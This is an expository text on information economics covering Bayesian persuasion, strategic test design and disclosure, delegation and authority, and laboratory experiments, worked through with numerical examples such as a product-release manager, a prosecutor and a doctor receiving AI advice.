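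The guarantee for two states requires the observer to know the state exactly. In the release example he sees only an imperfect test, and fact-finding can hurt the manager more. With a prior of 0.2 and a test of quality 0.7, the cautious observer is only just willing to report truthfully, and the manager's expected payoff is 0.38. Suppose she first runs a weak public inspection that is equally likely to move the probability of danger to 0.19 or 0.21. At 0.19, he still reports truthfully and her expected payoff is 0.396. At 0.21, a clearance from his test leaves a 0.102 probability of danger, just above his threshold, so he reports a flag whatever the test shows. She learns nothing from him and releases everything, for an expected payoff of 0.16. The inspection therefore lowers her expected payoff from 0.38 to 0.28. She would avoid this loss if she could keep the inspection's result from him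 until he had reported.

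## When the observer chooses the test and what to disclose

An observer who can report anything without penalty has trouble influencing a decider who distrusts him. Evidence she can check is harder to dismiss. In this section, the observer can't fake a result, but he chooses which test to run and can sometimes withhold the result.

### The prosecutor's investigation

The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example decides which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to question, and the law requires him to report everything he finds. If the prior probability of guilt is 0.3, an investigation that always uncovers the truth leads to conviction 30 percent of the time. He can raise that rate to 60 percent by choosing a less accurate investigation.

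His best investigation points to guilt for every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones, and to innocence for the rest. Out of 1,000 defendants, 300 are guilty and 700 innocent, so it points to guilt for 300 guilty people and 300 innocent ones. A defendant with this result is as likely to be guilty as innocent, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 600 people, although she knows that only 300 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions.

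The judge decides correctly for 700 defendants, the 300 guilty people she convicts and the 400 innocent people she acquits. She would also have been right about 700 if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation. The investigation is therefore worth 0.6 to the prosecutor and nothing to the judge.

When the judge acquits, she is certain the defendant is innocent. If the investigation cleared some guilty people, the prosecutor could gain by making it point to guilt for them too. When she convicts, she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. If she strictly preferred to convict, the prosecutor could make the investigation point to guilt for a few more innocent people, and she would still convict everyone it pointed to. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that both properties hold widely when an observer designs the best test for himself.

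### Finding the best test from a graph

The observer can also choose a test using the graph of v(p), his expected payoff when both parties put the probability of danger at p. As on the manager's graph, his expected payoff from a test with two results is the height at the prior of the straight line joining the graph's points at the two posteriors. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that any set of posteriors that averages to the prior can be produced by some test, so he can get the payoff given by any such line.

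The graph of the highest payoff he can reach at each prior is called the concave envelope of v. It looks like a string pulled tight over the graph of v. He can't gain from testing at priors where the string touches the graph. At any other prior, his best test produces posteriors at the nearest points on either side where the string touches the graph.

For the salesman, who earns 1 from every release, v(p) is 1 up to the manager's threshold of 0.25 and 0 above it. The string is flat at 1 up to p = 0.25, then falls in a straight line to 0 at p = 1. At a prior of 0.3, its height is 0.7/0.75, or about 0.93. His best test therefore leaves the manager either believing that the probability of danger is exactly 0.25, in which case she releases the product, or certain that it is dangerous.

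To turn these posteriors into a test, he uses Bayes' rule:

P(result | state) = P(state | result) × P(result) / P(state)

The test clears a dangerous product with probability 0.25 × 0.93/0.3, or 0.78. By the same formula, it clears every safe product. Out of 1,000 products, it clears 700 safe ones and 233 dangerous ones.

| Test, with a prior of 0.3 | Share of products released | Manager's payoff | Salesman's payoff | Cautious observer's payoff |
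|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salesman's choice | 0.93 | 0 | 0.93 | −1.40 |
| Perfect | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The manager's gain from releasing 700 safe products cancels her loss of 3 on each of the 233 dangerous ones, so she does no better than if she held everything without a test.

The cautious observer's graph dips below 0 before the manager's threshold. A string stretched over it runs straight from 1 at p = 0 to 0 at p = 1 and touches the graph only at those two ends, so he chooses a perfect test.

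The distributor would also choose a perfect test, because he too wants safe products released and dangerous ones held. The salesman chooses a misleading test because he wants to sell a product even when everyone knows it is dangerous.

This agreement may not hold when no perfect test is available. If the best available test has quality 0.7, the observer can use it as it is, add noise to it or run no test. The cautious observer runs no test, because any version that led the manager to release a product would leave him worse off. The salesman adds noise so that the test also clears about half the products it would otherwise flag. This raises the probability of danger after a clearance to 0.25, and he sells 80 percent of products instead of 58 percent.

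A stricter decider gets better evidence from the salesman. If the manager's loss from a dangerous release were 9, the salesman would have to get the probability of danger down to 0.10, so his test would clear only 26 percent of dangerous products. If her loss were 2.5, his test would clear 93 percent. Kamenica and Gentzkow find more generally that bringing the two parties' preferences closer can reduce how much the decider learns.

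The manager would therefore gain by committing to a stricter standard than her own threshold. If she can credibly promise to release only products that are certainly safe, the salesman's best response is to run a perfect test, and her payoff rises from 0 to 0.70.

### Influence by stopping early

The salesman doesn't need to design a special test if he can decide when to stop collecting evidence. In *A Theory of Influence* (2005), an earlier version of *Influence through ignorance* (2007), Brocas and Carrillo study a "leader" with free access to evidence that becomes public as soon as he collects it. He never knows more than the decider, and he can influence the decision only by choosing when to stop.

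Suppose the salesman runs a long series of small public checks, each of which moves the probability of danger slightly up or down. He stops as soon as it falls to 0.25, and otherwise continues until danger is almost certain. From a starting probability p, the chance that it falls to L before it rises to H is

(H − p)/(H − L)

With p = 0.3, L = 0.25 and H = 1, the chance of release is 0.93, the same as under his best single test. The accuracy of each small check affects only how long the process takes. A more accurate check is more likely to point the right way, but when its result is misleading, it moves beliefs further, and the two effects cancel.

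When the decider has a middle option, the leader may also stop after bad news. For example, a committee starts with a probability of 1/2 that a candidate is good. It will offer a permanent post at 2/3 or above, a temporary one from 1/3 up to 2/3, and nothing below 1/3. The chair gets 1 from a permanent appointment, whatever the candidate's ability. If a temporary appointment is worth more than 1/2 to him, he ends the discussion when the probability reaches either 2/3 or 1/3, and the committee gains nothing from what it has heard. If it is worth less, he stops only when the probability reaches 2/3 or the committee is nearly certain that the candidate is bad, and the candidate gets the permanent post about three times in four.

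A press release about the research, *Too much information?* (2008), gives the example of a drug company that must publish every finding. If early trials show no short-term side effects, the company may choose not to run follow-up trials before it sells the drug.

The decider has some protection if she can investigate for herself, even at a cost. Suppose the manager can find out the truth about a product for 0.15. She will check whenever a cleared product has more than a 0.05 probability of being dangerous, because the check then saves more than it costs. The salesman prefers to keep collecting evidence until the probability falls to 0.05. The chance of a release drops from 0.93 to 0.74, and her payoff rises from 0 to 0.59, although she never pays for a check. Brocas and Carrillo find the same pattern in their model. The leader's advantage shrinks as the decider's own information becomes cheaper,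 and disappears when it is free.

### Research until approval

Research usually costs money, and a company may give up before it has enough evidence for approval. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, study a researcher who pays for a continuous stream of public evidence and gains from approval whether the product is good or bad. At each moment he can continue, apply for approval or abandon the product. They compare three arrangements:

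- **Informer authority.** The researcher may apply only once, and the evaluator must then approve or reject. He applies as soon as she is indifferent, so she gains nothing from his research.
- **No commitment.** The evaluator can turn down an application and wait for more evidence. Because she doesn't pay for the research, she asks for more than the minimum that would satisfy her.
- **Evaluator commitment.** She announces a standard before the research begins and keeps to it.

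They match these loosely to the history of American drug regulation. In the early twentieth century, companies could decide when to market a drug, and doctors judged it on the evidence then available. A 1938 law made companies submit safety data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which gradually gained the power to ask for more. After amendments in 1962, the FDA could set standards before research started.

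When research is free and nobody minds waiting, the evaluator gets full information under either arrangement that lets her insist on more evidence. Costs change this because a higher standard discourages the researcher. In the release example, suppose the prior probability of danger is 0.3, the salesman pays for the research and waiting costs nothing. Suppose also that someone who starts with even odds would have to spend 0.35 on average to become 90 percent sure either way.

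| Highest probability of danger at which the manager releases | Probability at which the salesman gives up | Chance of release | Manager's payoff | Salesman's payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.11 |

Her best standard is close to 0.03. If she demands more certainty than that, the salesman abandons too many safe products after a run of bad results. If she can't commit to a standard, she does far worse, because she loses nothing by waiting here and would answer every application by asking for more evidence. He would then never begin the research.

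In Henry and Ottaviani's model, delay harms the evaluator, so she does eventually approve. She still does better by committing to a more lenient standard than she would otherwise insist on. The researcher gains too, because he is more likely to succeed. Henry and Ottaviani cite McClellan's result that the evaluator can do better still by starting with a firm standard and gradually lowering it when bad results would otherwise make the researcher quit.

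Their most surprising result is that informer authority gives the highest total payoff when research is expensive enough. In the release example with free research, the manager and the salesman together get 1.4 if she demands certainty and 0.93 if he needs only to reach her threshold. With the costs above, they get 0.76 under her preferred standard and 0.86 if he needs only to reach her threshold. A standard of 0.10 would raise the total to about 0.9, but she would not choose it because she ignores his costs and his profit.

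This ranking gives the company's profit the same weight as the patients' benefit. Someone who cared only about patients would never prefer informer authority, because it leaves the evaluator with no gain from the research. Henry and Ottaviani also consider a regulator who takes the company's research costs into account. This regulator may commit to a stricter standard than she would otherwise apply, to discourage excessive testing of unpromising drugs.

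### What silence tells the decider

The decider learns nothing from an observer's decision to stop testing early, because he is hiding nothing. But if he withholds a result, she can draw conclusions from his silence.

Suppose an item is equally likely to be worth 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and the seller has tested it and knows which. Buyers know that he has tested it, and they pay whatever they expect it to be worth. He can show them the result or keep quiet. If they paid the average of 3 for an item with no result, anyone holding a 4 or a 5 would disclose it. Silence would then mean 1, 2 or 3, so buyers would pay only 2. A seller with a 3 would now disclose, which would lower the price to 1.5, and a seller with a 2 would then disclose as well. In the end only sellers with a 1 stay silent, so buyers pay 1 for an item with no result.

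Economists call this process unravelling. It requires buyers to know that the seller has a result. If they think he may have none, they can't be sure from his silence that he is hiding a bad one.

In the release example, suppose the prior probability of danger is 0.2, so the manager releases by default, and the test has quality 0.7. The salesman has a result for half of the products, but she can't tell which. He discloses clearances and hides flags, so when he is silent, he either has no result or is hiding a flag. The probability of danger given silence is 0.246, just below her threshold, so she releases everything. If she could see every result he has, her payoff would be 0.29 instead of 0.20. Once she thinks the chance that he has a result is more than about 53 percent, she holds any product he is silent about, and hiding a flag no longer gets the product released.

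### Why a duty to disclose can reduce testing

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that requiring sellers to publish their results, an obvious remedy, can lead a seller not to test at all. In their model, the seller tests and discloses what he learns if disclosure is voluntary.

The five-value example shows why. Suppose the seller initially knows no more than the buyers and can secretly test the item for 0.1. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers can't safely assume that a silent seller hasn't tested. If they did, they would pay 3 for his item. He could then test in secret, disclose a 4 or a 5 and sell anything else for 3, for an average price of 3.6. Buyers know this, so they treat silence as a sign of a bad result, and he has to test to avoid that suspicion. He sells at an average price of 3 and keeps 2.9 after paying for the test.

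If the law requires the seller to disclose any result, silence can only mean that he hasn't tested. Buyers pay 3 for the untested item, so he skips the test and saves the 0.1. The duty to disclose makes him better off and leaves buyers with no information. Under the same rule, the salesman would also run no test when the prior is 0.2, because the manager releases by default. She would lose the 0.18 that a test of quality 0.7 is worth to her. To get that information, she would need a rule that requires him to test as well as disclose.

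Penalties for hiding bad news can also discourage firms from disclosing good news. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, study firms that risk lawsuits if they fail to disclose unfavourable information. This risk gives investors less reason to treat silence as a bad sign and firms less reason to publish favourable information. Marinovic and Varas nevertheless conclude that stricter liability may be an efficient way to inform investors, particularly when disclosure would reveal commercial secrets.

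Sellers who can choose both the test and what to disclose tend to favour simple tests. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that in equilibrium the test and disclosure policy minimise the value of an item with no disclosed result, which usually leads to pass/fail certificates. They argue that a planner who raised the pass mark could improve buyers' information and reduce spending on testing. A monopoly certifier also sets a higher standard, but does so to increase its own revenue, and fewer sellers take the test.

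### How much commitment the observer needs

Kamenica and Gentzkow's model requires some commitment from the observer, but less than it first appears to. A common objection to the model is that few observers can bind themselves to a test. A prosecutor who dislikes the first forensic report can order another, and a company can run a second trial.

Kamenica and Gentzkow point to several settings where the assumption is reasonable. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and they already want to disclose evidence of guilt. Major medical journals require researchers to register a trial before they enrol patients. A soft-drink company that runs a public taste test can't hide which test it ran or what the result was.

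Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, adds that the outcomes stay the same if the observer sees the result privately and may withhold it, as long as the decider knows which test he chose and can verify anything he discloses. The decider then treats silence as bad news, as the buyers did. Henry and Ottaviani show that the observer doesn't even need to commit to a test design when he can stop research at any time. Under informer authority, his payoff approaches what he would get from the best test he could design as the costs of research and delay fall towards zero.

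The commitment can be a policy, as in Edward Lazear's model of police patrols, which Kamenica describes. In the model, the police choose how predictable to be. Suppose 20 officers can each watch one of 100 miles of road, and drivers obey the speed limit only where they think the chance of meeting an officer is at least one in three. If officers choose their miles at random, the chance is one in five everywhere, and drivers speed on all 100 miles. If officers always watch the same 20 miles, drivers slow down only there. The police do best by announcing that they will patrol 60 particular miles, choosing among those at random, and keeping to that plan. Drivers then obey the limit on all 60.

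The problem is harder when the observer can run extra tests in secret. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, January 2026), the observer first runs a public test, then can run more privately and disclose only the results he likes. The decider doesn't know how many private tests he can run. The paper's motivating case is a drug company that must register and report certain trials but can run others after approval and delay or conceal the findings.

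The damage from secret tests depends on whether the observer still has something to gain after the public test. After a clearance the manager already releases the product, and after a flag she is certain that it is dangerous, so no further evidence could help the salesman. His best test therefore works just as well when he can run others in secret.

The observer may gain from testing secretly when the decider has a middle action. In an example from Dai and colleagues, his payoff equals her action, which is 0 if the probability of a good state is below 1/3, 2 if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and 3 if it is higher. If the prior is 0.2, his best public test sometimes raises the probability to exactly 1/3, and she takes action 2. He is then tempted to run a secret test that reveals the state and disclose the result only if the state is good. If she suspects this, his silence lowers her probability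 below 1/3, and she takes action 0.

Dai and colleagues prove that the observer can't get the payoff he would have had with full commitment when the best public test allows this kind of gain and the decider is uncertain enough about how many extra tests he can run. If she knows the number, he can remove her suspicion by running that many uninformative tests and disclosing every result. Registering trials after approval as well as before it would address the same suspicion if companies complied.

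Even without any of these forms of commitment, the observer can't gain more than he does in the model. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove this for every game of communication with the same payoffs and prior. If the manager reasons correctly, the salesman can't raise the chance of release above 93 percent by being vague, staying silent or lying.

The model also assumes that the observer begins with no private information. Jiang (2024), in *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender*, considers an observer who already knows something about the product and pays for his test, so his choice of test hints at what he knows. If favourable results are not much more expensive to obtain than unfavourable ones, confident observers choose more informative tests to set themselves apart, and the decider learns more than she would if the observer's confidence were public knowledge. If favourable results cost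 much more, as when a start-up pays its engineers a bonus for each feature that works, confident and doubtful observers may choose the same test. The decider may then learn less than she would from an observer who knew nothing in advance.

To choose the best test, the observer also needs to know the decider's prior. The salesman's test brings the manager exactly to her threshold when her prior is 0.30. If her prior is 0.31, she still puts the probability of danger at 0.26 after a clearance, so she holds everything. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) studies a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40 percent of defendants. If earlier prosecutors all tried to maximise convictions, 20 percent of defendants are guilty, but if they all tried to minimise them, 70 percent are. The prosecutor's safest plan is to assume 20 percent and use an investigation that points to guilt for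 every guilty defendant and a quarter of the innocent ones. This guarantees a conviction rate of at least 40 percent.

A salesman who thought the manager's prior might be as high as 0.35 would protect himself in the same way, by clearing only 62 percent of dangerous products. If her prior turned out to be 0.30, he would sell 89 percent of products instead of 93 percent, and her payoff would rise from 0 to 0.14.

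## How authority over the decision affects the effort put into evidence

When gathering evidence takes effort, an observer has less reason to do it if the decider may overrule him, because his findings are then worth less to him. The decider may therefore have to choose between controlling the decision and having good evidence for it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives a widely used model of this trade-off.

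### Formal and real authority

Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. A board of directors has formal authority over a chief executive's plans if it has the right to reject them. But if the board knows too little to judge the plans and approves whatever the chief executive proposes, the chief executive has real authority.

In the model, a principal hires an agent to look into several possible projects. The agent is the observer, and the principal is the decider unless she hands the decision to him. All the projects look the same at first, and some are bad enough that neither party would choose one blindly. The model uses these quantities:

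- B is the principal's profit from her favourite project, and b is the agent's private benefit from his, such as better career prospects or easier work.
- α is the share of B she can expect if his favourite goes ahead, and β is the share of b he can expect if hers does. These are the congruence parameters. Both are above 0, and they equal 1 if the parties' interests coincide.
- e is the probability that the agent learns what every project is worth, and E is the probability that the principal does. Each party chooses a probability and pays for it in effort, at costs g_A(e) and g_P(E).

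The parties first settle who has formal authority, and then both investigate. The party without authority can propose an option, and the party with authority chooses. Pay can't solve the incentive problem, either because the agent is too risk-averse for bonuses to motivate him or because no contract can tie his pay to the principal's benefit.

If the principal keeps authority, she chooses her favourite project when she knows which it is. Otherwise she accepts the agent's proposal, if he has one. The expected payoffs are:

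- principal: EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)
- agent: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e)

If she delegates, the agent chooses his own favourite when he knows which it is, and otherwise follows her suggestion:

- principal: eαB + (1 − e)EB − g_P(E)
- agent: eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g_A(e)

The agent increases his effort until its marginal disutility, g_A′(e), equals its expected marginal benefit. When the principal has authority, the agent's knowledge helps him only if she has none, so he stops where g_A′(e) = (1 − E)b. When he has authority, knowing the projects gives him b instead of the Eβb he could expect from her suggestion, so he stops where g_A′(e) = (1 − βE)b. For a given E, he therefore exerts more effort when he has authority, provided β is below 1 and the principal sometimes knows the projects. If she never does, she has no basis for overruling him, and delegation doesn't change his effort.

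Suppose his effort costs e²/2, his private benefit is 0.6, β is 0.5 and the principal is informed half the time. His effort is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 if she can overrule him and 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 if he decides. With B equal to 1, these are her payoffs before the cost of her own search:

| Who decides | Agent's effort | Her payoff if α = 0.9 | Her payoff if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | 0.30 | 0.635 | 0.575 |
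| Agent | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

She gains from delegating when his favourite project gives her more than 75 percent of her best profit. At 90 percent (α = 0.9), she would lose 0.015 by giving up control if his effort stayed the same, but his extra effort is worth 0.06 to her. At 50 percent (α = 0.5), she loses 0.075 by giving up control and gains nothing from his extra effort, because she can already expect 0.5 from her own knowledge whenever he finds nothing.

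Aghion and Tirole also let the principal choose her own effort. She investigates less after delegating, because she can use what she learns only when the agent's search has failed. If α is 0.9 and her search costs 0.73E², she is informed half the time when she keeps authority and 34 percent of the time when she delegates. Delegating raises the agent's effort to 0.50 and her payoff after search costs from 0.45 to 0.53, a larger gain than when her effort was fixed.

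The model applies to a search for good options. But when both sides know in advance what the agent must not do, such as embezzling money, closer checking improves his behavior. Aghion and Tirole point to Du Pont and General Motors, which officially gave their divisions more responsibility to encourage initiative. They acknowledge that conclusive evidence would require more thorough studies. The next section describes laboratory experiments on authority.

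### What the observer tells a decider who can overrule him

Authority also affects whether the agent helps the principal to learn. Suppose that, before either of them investigates, he can pass on something that would make her search easier. If she has authority, he gets βb if she becomes informed and eb on average if she does not. He therefore helps her only if β is greater than e.

In the example, β is 0.5 and his effort is 0.30, so he would help. If β were 0.2, his effort would still be 0.30, but he would expect 0.12 when she was informed and 0.18 when she was not, so he would keep quiet. An agent who has authority gains from her knowledge whatever β is, because he uses it only when he has found nothing himself. Giving the decision to an observer with very different interests can therefore make him more open with her and also make him work harder, at least if telling her is no burden to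 him.

Delegation has a weakness if the agent already knows of a project that he likes and the principal doesn't. A referee raised this case with Aghion and Tirole. Suppose the project would give him 0.4 without any investigation. If he has authority, finding his favourite would gain him only 0.2 more, so his effort falls to 0.20, below the 0.30 he would put in under her authority. Aghion and Tirole reply that she should rule out the project beforehand, or keep a veto if she can recognise it only later. She can also let him start without approval but keep the right to stop him at a cost, so that she intervenes only when enough is at stake.

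### Taking away the middle option

A decider can even encourage effort by ruling out an action that both parties would sometimes want. Szalay (2005), in *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options*, gives an example that can be read as a decision about a product. The manager can release it, restrict it to trained users or hold it. Each party gets the payoff shown:

| State | Probability | Release | Restrict | Hold |
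|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3/8 | 0 | −4 | −16 |
| Moderately risky | 1/4 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Dangerous | 3/8 | −16 | −4 | 0 |

Without evidence, both parties prefer to restrict the product, and each expects a payoff of −3. If the observer learns the state, each gets 0. The observer will therefore spend up to 3 on an investigation that is worth 6 to the two of them together.

If the manager rules out restriction, a decision without evidence gives each of them −7 and a decision with evidence gives each of them −1, so the observer will now spend up to 6 on evidence. Ruling out restriction does more harm when the manager has no evidence, because restriction is then always the best choice, whereas with evidence it is best only a quarter of the time.

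If the investigation costs 3.5, the observer carries it out only when restriction is banned. The ban raises the manager's payoff from −3 to −1 and lowers the observer's from −3 to −4.5, so she can pay him 1.5 in compensation and still gain 0.5. If the investigation costs more than 4, his loss from the ban is greater than her gain. If it costs less than 3, he would investigate anyway, and the ban only removes a useful option.

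Szalay suggests that this is why a judge may have to acquit or convict, with no verdict in between. The manager must keep to the ban after the evidence arrives, even if the product turns out to be moderately risky and both parties would prefer to restrict it. Szalay contrasts this with earlier work on observers who get information without effort but whose preferences differ from the decider's. A decider facing such an observer does better to exclude extreme options, as the manager did by following recommendations on safeguards only up to 0.9.

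### A demanding standard

Effort can also fall short when several people share the benefit of a good decision but each has to do their own research. Li (2001), in *A Theory of Conservatism*, shows that such a group can get its members to gather more evidence by committing to a rule that rejects the option it initially favours unless the evidence for that option is strong.

The release example shows the effect with one observer. Suppose he has the manager's payoffs of 1, −3 and 0, the prior probability of danger is 0.2, and he can pay for an investigation that reveals the truth nine times in ten and otherwise finds nothing. The manager normally releases the product unless she learns it is dangerous. His payoff before costs is then 0.2 without the investigation and 0.74 with it, so he will pay up to 0.54. If she commits to hold unless he proves the product safe, those payoffs become 0 and 0.72,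 so he will pay up to 0.72.

If investigating costs the investigator 0.6, he does it only under the stricter rule, which raises the decision-maker's payoff from 0.2 to 0.72. If it costs him 0.5, he would investigate under either rule, and the stricter one lowers her payoff by 0.02 because she has to hold back products about which he found nothing. She must be able to check his evidence, since otherwise he would claim that those products were safe too.

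Henry and Ottaviani's drug evaluator gained by committing to a more lenient standard because she would otherwise have asked for too much evidence, whereas the manager here would otherwise have released the product with none. In their review *Decision-making in Committees*, Li and Suen (2009) conclude that excessive caution, voting and delay can each partly remedy weak incentives of this kind.

### Rival advocates

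In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explain why a decider might employ people to argue for opposite sides instead of one impartial investigator. The problem with a single investigator is easiest to see when pay can depend only on the final decision. Suppose one search looks for evidence in favour of a change, another looks for evidence in favour of the opposite change, and each succeeds 60 percent of the time. If both succeed, the findings cancel out and the decider keeps to her default, as she would with no evidence.

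An investigator who is paid a bonus when the decision moves away from the default has a 60 percent chance of getting it if he makes one search, but only a 48 percent chance if he makes both, so he won't make the second. A bonus for keeping the default would reward him for doing nothing, and no combination of the two bonuses would get him to make both searches.

Each of two advocates earns a bonus if the decision moves in his favor. An advocate who doesn't search for evidence has no chance of earning the bonus, while one who searches has a 24 percent chance if his rival also searches. If the bonus is large enough, both advocates search. Each is willing to hide evidence against his own side, but his rival is searching for that same evidence.

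*Partisan Advocates* extends this work to contracts that reward the information provided as well as the decision. It finds that people who already favour one side cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially as advocates.

### An observer who disagrees

A difference of opinion can motivate an observer to gather evidence even without a bonus. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) studies an adviser who wants the same thing as the decider but starts from a different prior.

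Suppose a manager sets the level of safeguards for a product, and both parties lose the square of the gap between that level and the true hazard. She expects a hazard of 5 and her adviser expects 6, each with a variance of 1. He can run a test whose error also has a variance of 1, so anyone who sees the reading moves their estimate halfway towards it. If the result is public, the test is worth the following to him:

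| Adviser | His expected loss without the test | With the test | Value of the test to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the manager | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Disagrees, and she decides | 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Disagrees, and he decides | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The adviser who disagrees with the manager values the test more because he expects it to bring her closer to his view, as in Kartik, Lee and Suen's theorem. Che and Kartik call this the "persuasion" motive. If he controlled the safeguards, he would have nobody to persuade and would work no harder than an adviser who agreed with her. Che and Kartik therefore find that delegation can discourage effort. In Aghion and Tirole's model, delegation encourages effort because the agent no longer fears that the principal will learn enough to overrule him, whereas here only the adviser's evidence can change the manager's mind.

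Disagreement does harm if the person gathering the evidence can hide the result, because he will keep some readings from the manager. After a reading of 4, he would want safeguards of 5, but the manager would lower them to 4.5 if she saw it. If she would stay at 5 when he says nothing, he would hide that reading and any other between 3 and 5.

Once she suspects this, she treats silence as a sign of a low reading and lowers the safeguards anyway. That gives him a second reason to investigate, because he needs something to show her. Che and Kartik call this the motive to "avoid prejudice." An adviser who disagrees more with the decider gathers more evidence but reveals less of what he finds. Che and Kartik show that a decider who can choose from a wide range of advisers should pick one who disagrees with her somewhat.

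### Why a decider may prefer to know less

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal who knows more is more likely to overrule the agent, which discourages him from gathering information. She can't solve this by promising not to investigate the matter herself, because she would want to investigate once he had done his work. But she can make herself too busy to do so. Aghion and Tirole show that the best number of subordinates for a superior is always higher than it would be if everyone's effort stayed the same, because her lack of time makes each of them work harder. A promise to take her afternoons off wouldn't have the same effect, since nothing would stop her from going back to the office.

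Ignorance can also make a principal's threat credible. In a 1995 paper by Jacques Crémer, as Aghion and Tirole describe it, a principal publicly chooses how accurately to monitor an agent's ability. More accurate monitoring gives the agent less reason to work hard to prove himself.

Suppose half of all agents are able, and an able agent succeeds if he works and fails if he doesn't. The others always fail. Keeping his job adds 1 to an agent's payoff, and working subtracts 0.4. The principal wants to keep able agents and replace the rest.

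If the principal sees only whether a project succeeds or fails, she takes failure as a sign that the agent isn't able and dismisses him, because a replacement has an even chance of being better. An able agent therefore works, and half the projects succeed. If she can see ability directly, she keeps an able agent even after he fails. He knows this, so he doesn't work, and every project fails. She would be better off if she could commit to dismissing anyone who fails, but an able agent knows that she would still want to keep him.

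In this example she loses nothing by not monitoring ability, because success reveals it. If luck also affected the results, she would sometimes dismiss an able agent by mistake, and she would have to weigh those errors against the agent's extra effort. The agent must also be sure that she can't look secretly.

### When advice replaces the decider's own search

Just as a well-informed decider can discourage the observer, free advice can lead the decider to investigate less. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study a person who receives advice from an AI system and then decides how much more to investigate herself. They ask whether her final decisions improve, without counting the resources she uses to investigate.

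In the main example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient. Not treating has a payoff of 0. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 are severely ill and would gain 3 from treatment, 300 are at low risk and would gain 1, and the other 600 would lose 3. The doctor can run tests of any accuracy, and the cost rises with how much they reduce her uncertainty. The advice identifies every severely ill patient without error but does not distinguish between the other two groups.

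| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill patients treated | 86 | 100 |
| Low-risk patients treated | 133 | 0 |
| Patients harmed by treatment | 9 | 0 |
| Average payoff from the decisions | 0.364 | 0.300 |
| Average cost of her own tests | 0.244 | 0 |
| Average payoff after costs | 0.120 | 0.300 |

Without advice, a doctor's tests help her find both groups who would benefit from treatment, the severely ill and the low-risk patients. Once advice has identified the severely ill, the gain from finding the low-risk patients is too small to justify more testing. She leaves everyone else untested and untreated, and the quality of her decisions falls by 17.6 percent.

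The advice makes the doctor better off by 0.18 per patient because it saves her the cost of testing. A hospital that cared as much about patients as she does but bore none of that cost would lose 0.064 per patient, so it would rather she did not get the advice.

Chen and colleagues prove that when there are only two states, advice can't lower the quality of decisions in this way, whatever the actions and payoffs. The result holds for a broad class of search costs that includes the one in the example. The problem therefore can't arise in the release example if the manager's search costs belong to that class.

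With three or more states, improving the advice can first lower the quality of decisions and then raise it. As the share of patients for whom the doctor receives the advice rises from 0 to 100 percent, the average quality of her decisions falls linearly from 0.364 to 0.300. If the system then reveals the exact condition of some patients instead, quality rises again. It returns to 0.364 when the system does this for about one patient in five and reaches 0.600 when it does so for all of them.

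Advice can also redirect a search without ending it. In another example, a classifier sorts cases into four categories. A correct answer is worth 30 in three important categories and 5 in a routine one. Without advice, the decider looks only for the three important categories. Advice that a case is probably routine leads her to give some attention to the routine category, and the average quality of her decisions falls by about 0.6 percent.

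The model assumes a fully rational decider, so these results don't depend on her trusting the advice too much. Chen and colleagues recommend that anyone assessing such a system record people's follow-up tests and searches as well as their final decisions.

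## What laboratory experiments show

Firms that delegate decisions usually differ in other ways from firms that don't, so company records rarely show how delegation affects people's effort. In a laboratory, researchers can change who decides, or whether a message can be false, and keep everything else the same. They also set the payoffs, so they can calculate what people who cared only about money would do and compare it with what participants did. But laboratory experiments are less realistic. In the two whose results are reported most fully below, most participants were students who earned about $35 in an hour or two. They played with a randomly chosen partner each round, so they had no reputation to protect.

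### Paying for evidence under someone else's authority

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a card game and ran it with 504 participants in Zurich. A principal and an agent must choose one of 36 cards. One card lies face up and gives each of them 10 points. The other 35 cards lie face down and are the principal's favourite, the agent's favourite and 33 worthless cards. Each player gets 40 points from their own favourite and either 20 or 35 from the other player's, depending on the treatment.

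The principal starts with the right to choose the card and can give that right to the agent. Each player then privately buys a chance of seeing all the cards. A chance of e costs 25e² points, so a 5 percent chance costs about 0.06 points and a 50 percent chance costs 6.25 points. The player without the right to choose then recommends a card, and the other player chooses one.

An agent without the right to choose is in the observer's position. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, what he knows helps him only if the principal has seen nothing. His favourite card pays him 30 more than the face-up card, so if she has a probability E of seeing the cards, seeing them is worth 30(1 − E) to him. He had good reason to expect an informed principal to overrule him, since informed principals with the right to choose took their own favourite every time.

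The table gives the average chance that agents bought, in percent.

| Points from the other player's favourite | Principal decides: predicted | Principal decides: actual | Agent decides: predicted | Agent decides: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal 20, agent 35 | 25 | 22.8 | 45 | 68.1 |
| Principal 20, agent 20 | 25 | 14.3 | 55 | 68.3 |
| Principal 35, agent 35 | 35 | 26.5 | 45 | 58.7 |
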